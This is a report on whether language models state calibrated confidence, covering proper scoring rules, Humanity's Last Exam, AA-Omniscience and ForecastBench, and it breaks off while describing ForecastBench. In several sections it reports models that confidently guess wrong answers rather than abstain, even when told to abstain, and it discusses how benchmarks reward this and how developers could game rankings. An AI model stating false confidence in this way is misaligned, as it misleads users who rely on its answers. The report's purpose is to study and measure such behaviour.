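# Testing Whether Language Models Report Calibrated Beliefs, and Whether Public Scores Push Developers to Improve

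## What calibration is and how a score can reward honest reporting

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach probabilities to what they write, for example a 70% chance that a bill becomes law this year or 95% confidence that a date is right. A single outcome rarely shows whether such a probability was a good one, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, but a long run of outcomes can. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance should happen. This report covers whether outsiders can check if a model's stated probabilities deserve trust, and whether publishing the results leads developers to improve them.

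Meteorologists worked on the first question long before language models existed, and most of the tools now in use come from them.

### Calibration and discrimination

People want forecasters to have discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. A forecaster can have either without the other.

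Suppose 33% of the questions in a set resolve Yes (forecasters say a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known). A forecaster who answers 33% to every question is perfectly calibrated. But the answers are useless, because they don't help anyone tell which events will happen, and anyone who knew the overall rate could have given them without reading the questions.

The most common measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score, reflects this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. Someone who is always certain scores 0 if they are always right and 1 if they are always wrong, while someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster who always says 33% gets 0.67² on a third of the questions and 0.33² on the rest, which averages about 0.22, barely better than answering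 50% every time.

The statisticians Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the same point in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard review of the subject. They write that weather forecasts that merely repeat the historical average for the date are "calibrated by construction, but often lack sharpness". Sharpness is how much the probabilities concentrate on particular outcomes. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

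Discrimination without calibration is less familiar. A forecaster might say 6% before every event that happens and 2% before every event that does not. These forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, but 6% is far too low for events that always happen. A user who had noticed the pattern could still use it to predict which events will happen, which is impossible with the forecaster who always says 33%.

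### Measuring calibration

Evaluators usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They group forecasts by stated probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), then plot each group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the stated probabilities were too high.

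An early version, in the form of a table, appears in the field's founding paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which sorted 85 rain forecasts into five groups. In the lowest group, with stated probabilities under 20%, it rained 7% of the time. In the highest, with stated probabilities of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts did separate wet occasions from dry ones, but the forecasters needed to adjust the probabilities they stated.

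Expected calibration error, or ECE, compresses the diagram into one number. For each group the evaluator takes the gap between average stated probability and observed frequency, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |fₖ − oₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, N is the total number of forecasts, fₖ is the average stated probability in the group, and oₖ is the share of its events that happened. The same calculation works for factual answers if we count a correct answer as an event that happened.

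One weakness of ECE is that it ignores discrimination, so the forecaster who always says 33% gets a perfect score of zero. *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's survey of AI forecasting systems, describes a model that answers 50% to everything as perfectly calibrated but useless. Such a model would be perfectly calibrated only if half of the events happened.

The other weakness is that the ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 62% to each of fifty questions, of which 36 resolve Yes, and 68% to each of another fifty, of which 29 resolve Yes. If one group covers everything from 60 to 70%, the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. If the evaluator splits that group at 65%, the same forecasts have an ECE of 0.10, because each half is off by ten points.

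Very narrow groups cause the opposite problem. Each holds few forecasts, so chance alone can create gaps between the stated probability and the share that come true. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on twenty unrelated questions, the share that come true will typically miss 70% by about eight points. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore be expected to have an ECE of about 0.08 with groups of that size. Two published ECE figures are comparable only if the evaluators used similar groups and similar numbers of questions.

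### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score responds to calibration and to discrimination at once, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the contributions. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divides it into three terms, which forecasters now usually write as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability here measures miscalibration. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups with very different observed frequencies, so it is closely related to discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and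 equals b(1 − b) if a share b of them resolve Yes.

The split follows from the mean squared error within a group where every forecast is f and a share o of the events happen, which is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaged over groups, the first part is the reliability term and the second equals uncertainty minus resolution.

For example, three hypothetical forecasters each answer the same 100 questions, 33 of which resolve Yes. The first gives every question a 33% chance of Yes. The second gives 50 questions a 10% chance and the other 50 a 56% chance, and both rates are correct, since 5 of the first group and 28 of the second resolve Yes. The third divides the questions the same way but is overconfident, giving the two groups chances of 0% and 80%.

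| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 10% or 56% | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.168 |
| 0% or 80% | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.202 |

The first two forecasters are equally good by ECE, and the third is poor. The third is overconfident but still beats the first on the Brier score, because its forecasts help sort the questions by likely outcome. Anyone with a record of its past answers could easily turn it into the second forecaster by replacing 0% with 10% and 80% with 56%. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in weather forecasting, state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Adjusting the first forecaster's 33% would therefore not help sort the questions.

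*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that other scores of the same family split in the same way. Murphy's version also has the grouping problem, because it needs forecasts that take a limited number of values, so evaluators often have to round the data first. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* describes the resulting terms as biased estimates of what a very large sample would give. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, terms computed from a finite sample give too optimistic a picture of the score that correcting the forecasts could achieve.

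The uncertainty term matters most to people reading league tables. If only 5% of questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score below 0.05, far better than the second forecaster in the table, despite having no skill. In its public guide to these methods, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Gneiting and Raftery therefore say that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions.

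Where they did not, meteorologists often report a skill score, which measures how much of the possible improvement over a simple reference forecast the forecaster achieved. If the reference is always saying 33%, the second forecaster's skill is about 24%. This helps, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores in general do not make honest reporting the best policy, even when the underlying score does. For the Brier score, this problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

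### Why honesty is the best policy under some scores

That property, of making honest reporting the best policy, was Brier's reason for proposing his score in the first place. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his complaint was that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". It is often easier, he observed, to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that would not push the forecaster in any undesirable direction. (His original formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale now usual for yes/no questions.)

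A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes a few lines. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. By its own lights, it will receive a score of (1 − q)² with probability p, and a score of q² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

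p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report does not affect the last term, p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, the single best report is p.

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives a worse score of 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. The score penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence of the same size, so reporting 50%, which is also twenty points from the belief, gives 0.25 as well.

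Not every measure of error rewards honest reporting. Absolute error, for example, is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability of q, the expected error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. An honest report of 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, a report of 90% gives 0.34, and a report of 100% gives the minimum, 0.30. A forecaster can therefore minimize expected absolute error by claiming certainty about any event they think more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the rule behind this, the linear score, as a measure that looks appealing but is improper.

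Counting right answers is a milder case. If a forecaster gets a point whenever the outcome it called more likely happens, an honest 70% earns as much as 51% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report earns the best expected score but some dishonest reports earn the same.

Brier's score is one of infinitely many strictly proper scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory to McCarthy's 1956 characterisation of such scores. In a 1971 paper, Leonard Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. Gneiting and Raftery extended the characterisation to nearly any kind of forecast in the 2007 journal version of their review.

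Under a strictly proper scoring rule where higher scores are better, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against its belief p, forms a bowl-shaped curve. If a forecaster always reports q, whatever it believes, its expected score follows a straight line that touches the curve at p = q and lies below it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the curve is how much expected score the forecaster loses by misreporting. For the Brier score, that gap is (q − p)². Any other bowl-shaped curve gives another strictly proper score, which differs in which misreports it penalizes most.

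### The log score

The main alternative to Brier's score is the log score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to I. J. Good in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of q scores ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The log score is also strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70%, −0.69 from reporting 50% and −0.76 from reporting 90%.

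So the log score penalizes overstatement nearly twice as much as understatement, while the Brier score penalized them equally. The two scores differ most near certainty. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets −4.6, twice the penalty for a wrong 90%, whereas the Brier penalty only rises from 0.81 to 0.98. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets minus infinity. The overconfident forecaster in the table gave 0% to five events that happened, so the log score would rank it last, behind the one who always says 33%, although the Brier score ranked it ahead. Under any proper score, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, but two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently.

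The same contrast appears with rare events. Saying 5% when the right figure is 1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0016, the same amount as saying 54% when the right figure is 50%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the first mistake is nearly eight times as large as for the second. For questions about unlikely disasters, the log score seems to measure the more important thing, which is a reason not to rely on the Brier score alone.

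However, one confident mistake can dominate an average of log scores, which makes the average noisy when there are few questions. accelxr adds that a cautious forecaster facing a short test may therefore move their answers towards 50% to avoid a very bad score. This is consistent with the proof of properness, which assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Economists state this assumption explicitly. *Dual Scoring*, for example, describes proper scoring rules as devices for obtaining probabilities from "rational, risk-neutral agents". Someone who dislikes a bad result more than they value an equally good one may do better, by their own standards, to report a probability that differs from their actual belief.

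### Belief, report and record

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement; quality, the match between forecasts and events; and value, the benefit to people who act on the forecast. Only consistency concerns honesty. For language models, it helps to distinguish an accurate belief, an honest report and a calibrated record. "Belief" here means the information inside a model that guides its answers on a question, whether or not its report reflects that information. A report is honest if it matches the belief. The record is the long list of reports and outcomes, and it is the only one of the three that can be used to compute a score.

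Honest reporting and calibration can easily occur without each other. Suppose a model's information makes a certain kind of event look 90% likely, and it reports 90% every time, but such events happen 60% of the time. Its reports are honest but poorly calibrated. Another model may have information that would separate nearly all the Yes questions from the No questions, yet report 33% for each of them. If a third of the questions resolve Yes, its record is perfectly calibrated even though its reports conceal that information. A developer might also notice that events a model rates at 90% usually happen about 60% of the time, and add a formula that corrects the number before the user sees it. Users are better off and the record is now calibrated, but the formula hasn't made the model's own reports more honest.

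A high resolution term over many questions is hard to get by luck, so it is evidence that the model's reports contained real information about the events. It indicates that the model knew at least that much, but not how much more it might have known, because a model that withheld some of its knowledge would have the same record as a model that knew only what it reported.

The statistician Robert Winkler wrote in *The Quantification of Judgment* (1967) that nobody can prove a human forecaster's stated probabilities match their judgements, because those judgements exist only in the forecaster's mind. His paper takes up Bruno de Finetti's proposal to use methods that would oblige forecasters to report what they think. Proper scores are one such method. They give forecasters a reason to be honest, but only if the forecasters have something to gain from the score.

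### Who has an incentive

A language model gains nothing from scoring well on a test, unlike a weather forecaster whose pay depends on the Brier score. The test's organisers store the model's answer and score it once the outcome is known, perhaps months later. This process doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Mentioning Brier scores in the prompt may alter the answer, but only through what the model learned in earlier training.

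A score acts as an incentive for a model when somebody uses it to train or select the model. In training, a developer can have a computer repeatedly adjust the parameters in whatever direction improves the score. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same procedure for statistical models generally. They choose a strictly proper score and find the parameters with the best average score on the data, and with enough data the estimate approaches the true values. A developer can also use a score more coarsely, by testing ten versions of a model and releasing the one with the best Brier score. Neither method requires the model to want anything. A proper score tends to favour versions whose stated probabilities make good use of the information they have, while absolute error would tend to favour versions that claim certainty.

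Language models are already trained with a proper score, but it doesn't directly score the confidence they state. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, usually with the log score as the objective. That score applies to the probabilities the model assigns internally to words. A stated probability, as in "I am 70% sure", is itself text, so predicting it well means writing the number a human author would have written, which may not be a good estimate.

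A public ranking creates an incentive for the company that built the model, rather than for the model itself, because rank can affect the company's reputation and sales. The proposal that public evaluation can move developers depends on this incentive. The two incentives can work together if a company that wants to rise in the ranking trains its models on a proper score. But the company also has easier options, such as fitting a correction formula to the kind of question on the test or entering only the version that happens to do best. The proof that a score is proper also doesn't extend to a ranking based on that score. It holds for a forecaster whose reward rises in step with its expected score, but a company may gain a great deal from first place and almost nothing from fourth. As in prize contests, an exaggerated forecast can then serve the company better than an honest one.

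## Confidence in factual answers: calibration curves and penalties for wrong answers

Calibration is easiest to test on factual questions, because the answers are already known. The harder part is finding out what probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. Evaluators can read the probabilities it assigns internally to words, if they have access to them. They can also ask it to write a percentage, or let it decline to answer and record when it does.

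### Probabilities inside the model

For its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it internally assigned to each answer letter with how often that letter was right. It tested the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the model after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two plots. The base model was well calibrated, but its calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning (training that rewards some responses over others).

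Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain the base model's good calibration by the log score it trains on. Suppose a model gives 90% to a set of continuations that turn up only 70% of the time. Scaling those probabilities down would improve its log score, and training is a search for exactly such improvements. They define miscalibration, δ, as the gap between how often the model produces text to which it assigns a probability above some cutoff and how often such text occurs in the training data. They then show that δ equals the slope of the training loss L when all those probabilities are multiplied by a factor s:

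δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1.

If training reaches a point where no small change to the model improves the log score, the slope and δ are both zero. A small δ is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns a single cutoff. Reinforcement learning optimises something other than the log score, so nothing in it keeps δ small.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and a version also trained on example conversations both learned from a proper score, and they were better calibrated. The third version was significantly miscalibrated. It had gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model towards the responses people prefer and does not use a proper score. The paper counts different wordings of the same answer together when measuring calibration, and by that measure even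 base models with a billion parameters or fewer did remarkably well. Reasoning step by step before answering, which most leading models now do, could also break the calibration.

Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that handle both images and text before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), an early test on American medical licensing questions, also found good calibration in GPT-4. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at a similar probability. The paper suggested that calibration may improve with scale, but very small base models have also had good results, so size alone is a doubtful explanation. How developers trained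 a model probably matters at least as much.

Users don't see a model's internal probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the models' own confidence with the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. The people's ECE was much higher, mostly because they trusted answers that were often wrong. Including a confidence number in the answer could close that gap, but only if the number is well calibrated, which good internal probabilities don't guarantee. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2022 that found information about accuracy both in models' internal activations and in their replies to plain-language questions. A written percentage can therefore convey some of this information, but how much depends on what post-training has taught the model to write.

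### Asking for a percentage

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked for the number directly. Their benchmark, a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 expert-written questions, many of them in advanced mathematics and most at graduate level. The prompt tells the model to give an answer and its confidence in that answer from 0% to 100%. A second model checks the answers against the key, and the organisers compute a root-mean-square calibration error:

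RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − oₖ)² ).

The RMS error uses the same quantities as the ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. On the same groups of answers, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE.

When the benchmark launched in early 2025, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89 percentage points. A model with that accuracy would have the same error if it claimed 92% confidence on every question. The table compares the launch figures with some of Scale's figures for more recent models, as of May 2026, from the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

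| Model | Figures from | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | launch | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | launch | 4.1 | 84 |
| o1 | launch | 8.0 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 24.4 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 36.2 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 46.4 | 51 |

Much of this improvement could have come from models answering more questions correctly, without any model stating lower confidence. If a model always claims 92% confidence, its error is 89 percentage points when it gets 3% of answers right and 46 points when it gets 46% right.

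But knowledge explains only part of the difference in calibration. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026, one model had an accuracy of 46.50% and a calibration error of 20, the lowest on the board. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46.44% and an error of 51. The two models faced the same questions and got almost the same number right, so the difference in error must come from the confidence they stated. The most accurate model on the board got 54.8% right and had an error of 39. Scale Labs calls calibration error an important metric but ranks models by accuracy, and its ranking method puts the two models with 46% in a tie.

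The way the organisers chose the questions makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. They tested every candidate question on several leading models and sent only those the models failed to human reviewers, about 13,000 out of more than 70,000 attempts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 70% sure of its answer to each of 100 candidate questions. It gets 70 right, and the organisers discard those. On the 30 that remain, the model stated 70% confidence and was always wrong, so its measured calibration error is 70 points even though it was calibrated on the full 100. The effect should be strongest for the models used as filters and weaker for later ones, which will still share some of the older models' mistakes. Phan and colleagues say that the low accuracy is partly by design, but they read the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination without allowing for how the questions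 were selected.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because a confident, correct answer can then be marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* entry. In the worst case, a model that answered every question in those subjects correctly and with full confidence would have a calibration error of about 30 percentage points. The team has since launched a version that it keeps correcting.

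Models' stated confidence may still be unreliable, but a benchmark built from questions they fail will show overconfidence almost by construction, and a different choice of questions can show the opposite. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked fifteen models for their confidence and scored it with the Brier score. Its largest source of miscalibration was a set of "unknowable" questions, on which models were underconfident, falling back on 25% confidence but answering correctly far more often than that.

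Five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence each time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among the models, 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of answers right. The one human tester scored 0.105 but got only 70.5% right.

The human's result is better than it looks, because when the event is "my answer is correct", the uncertainty term of the Brier score depends on the answerer's own accuracy, even if everyone gets the same questions. For the human, that term is 0.705 × 0.295, or 0.208, and the human's score was about half of that. For Gemini, the term is 0.143, so a score no better than Opus's would be less than 30% below it. The human was wrong more often but had a much clearer idea of which answers were wrong. One tester is too few to draw conclusions about people in general.

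### Distributions over quantities

Many useful questions ask for a quantity, such as a cost or a dose, and a model needs more than a single percentage to express its uncertainty about the answer. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for a probability distribution instead. They built 178 questions from three datasets: job postings from Glassdoor, company finances from Pitchbook, and the American health survey NHANES. A typical question asks for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. They picked the conditions at random, so the answers can be computed from the data but have probably never been published for a model to recall.

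The model chooses a type of distribution (normal, log-normal or beta) and sets its parameters. For comparison, Renda and colleagues drew five random records from the relevant group, for instance five patients, and computed the estimate that a statistician with no prior knowledge would make from them. They scored both with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

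F(x) is the stated probability that the quantity is at most x, y is the true value, and the bracket is 1 when x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. For any fixed x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the yes/no question "is the quantity at most x?". The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible x. Renda and colleagues report it under calibration, but that label is too narrow because the CRPS, like the Brier score, reflects both calibration and accuracy.

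These results are for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that was one of the best in the test. A CRPS ratio above 1 means the model did worse than the five records.

| Dataset | Closer to the truth than 5 records | Closer than 30 records | CRPS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 37% | 9% | 2.42 |
| Pitchbook | 51% | 51% | 1.01 |
| NHANES | 74% | 38% | 1.17 |

On the health questions, o4-mini usually beat the five-patient sample, but its CRPS was worse on average, as would happen if it occasionally missed by a lot. On company finances, a sample of thirty records was no harder to beat than a sample of five, probably because a few huge companies dominate the averages and a small sample easily misses them.

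The models' estimates tended to be too high. The truth should fall in the lowest quarter of a calibrated model's distribution 25% of the time, but it fell there more often for every model family. On the health questions, models were less accurate when they expressed more uncertainty through wider distributions, but this did not hold reliably on the other two datasets. Changing the prompt, the reasoning effort or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

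All the models tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The estimates were still useful. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's distribution with the real records, the result beat the records alone in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of records.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

A model may not express its uncertainty even when it has a fair estimate of it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper offers separate explanations for why models learn to produce such errors and why the errors survive post-training.

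The first cause of the errors is the statistics of the training text. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided it is calibrated in the sense that its δ is small. A base model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then lose this calibration, because people do state birthdays in the text it is trained to imitate.

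Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or an "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so it should answer however small p is. They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose main score is accuracy. A model that guesses when unsure will rank above one that has the same knowledge but abstains. Developers who train or select models to do well on such benchmarks will therefore end up with models that guess.

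Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and charge for errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right, p, is above the threshold, t, and abstain when it is below.

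With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper mistakenly prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3. At 60% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Ordinary grading would give it 0.6 on average for the same answer. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

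Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues want two changes in how AI evaluators use them. The instructions should state the confidence threshold, because a model can't sensibly choose between answering and abstaining without information about the penalty. The penalties should also be added to mainstream benchmarks, because another specialised hallucination test would do little while most benchmarks still reward guessing. Evaluators could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that a model abstains more, and its error rate falls accordingly, as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioral calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number.

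### A public index that penalises errors

The firm Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, took up part of this proposal within months. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote a program that generates questions from authoritative sources, and used it to produce 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains a times, its score is

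index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The index runs from −100 to 100 and deducts as many points for an error as it gives for a right answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i/(p + i + a), which is the share of errors among the questions the model did not get right.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the top accuracy of 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% means it got about 49% of the questions wrong, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but scored higher, at about −6, because its hallucination rate was 26%. These models were all instructed to abstain when unsure, so an instruction alone was not enough to stop the guessing.

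Scores have risen a lot since launch. In April 2026 the lowest hallucination rate on the index was 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test doesn't explain the rise. Training on the published questions does not appear to explain it either, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

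A model can get a high index by answering many questions correctly as well as by abstaining instead of answering wrongly. A model that never abstained and got 77% right would score 54, the same as Carbon. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its index implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, or roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

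The choice between them depends heavily on the penalty. The next table shows both scores recalculated under other penalties, assuming neither model changes which questions it answers.

| Cost of an error | Threshold t | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable might well abstain more if it were told that the penalty for a wrong answer was 9. The index can't show whether it would, because its instructions don't state a confidence threshold. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will abstain on questions where the scoring favours an answer, and so lose points for a reasonable reading of the instructions. Kalai and colleagues wanted to solve this problem with explicit thresholds.

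### What a threshold leaves out

Even an explicit threshold reveals very little about how confident a model is in each answer. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, and they get the same score if they are right. Suppose a model acts as if it were 99% sure of each answer in a group, but only 80% are right. Answering was still the right choice, so its overconfidence doesn't lower its score under the threshold rule. The Brier score would add a penalty of 0.19², or about 0.036 per answer, for the overstatement. The difference between 80% and 99% would matter to someone who needs to be 95% sure before acting, such as a doctor checking a dose.

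Using many thresholds fixes this, and is equivalent to using the Brier score. Suppose evaluators ask each question at every threshold t from 0 to 1, and multiply each score by 1 − t so that the huge penalties near 1 don't dominate the total. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q, so its total is q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubled, these are 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. Asking once for a percentage and applying the Brier score therefore gives a model the same incentives as asking at every threshold, with far less work.

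Kalai and colleagues object to relying on percentages because they can sound strange in conversation, as when a model says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. A benchmark can avoid this problem by collecting percentages in a separate field, as *Humanity's Last Exam* does. A stronger argument for letting models abstain is that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach 0% confidence to each answer, and still have a calibration error of zero, even though users would be better off without its answers.

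Developers can also game penalties by making a model abstain. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have scored 0 on their index at launch, enough for fourth place out of 36. They add that no real model came close to always abstaining, since the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. That is reassuring about models whose developers weren't yet aiming at the index. A developer who was aiming at it could raise a weak model's score to at most zero by making it abstain more often, but reaching 54 requires knowledge.

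Kalai and colleagues list some of the other difficulties as limitations. Right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because a biography with one wrong date differs from one that is wrong throughout. The ideal penalty would also reflect the harm an error does, which varies between users. They answer that three categories are at least better than two, and that an arbitrary threshold is fair as long as the model is given it.

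The claim that grading causes hallucination to persist is harder to assess. The survey shows how ten benchmarks award points, and the mathematics shows which policy scores best under that grading. Neither shows how much the benchmarks influence developers' post-training, or how far hallucination would fall if the grading changed. Finding out would require training otherwise identical models under the two kinds of grading and comparing how often they guess.

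## ForecastBench: language models against superforecasters

A model may have seen the answer to a factual question in training, so a good score can reflect memory as much as judgement. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having language models forecast events that haven't happened yet. The test is ongoing, and the organisers score the forecasts as the outcomes come in. They compare the models with superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments.

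The Forecasting Research Institute, where most of the ForecastBench team work, runs the test and publishes a leaderboard. In July 2026 it announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The significance of that result depends on how the organisers compare forecasters who never answered the same questions, and on how meaningful a good score is when forecasters can see a market price.

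### How a round works

The organisers' software refreshes a bank of questions each night and draws a set from it every two weeks. Each set now has 500 yes-or-no questions.

The software generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, by filling templates with data from public time series. The sources are ACLED (a record of conflicts and protests), the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. One question from September 2025 asked whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher a year later. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

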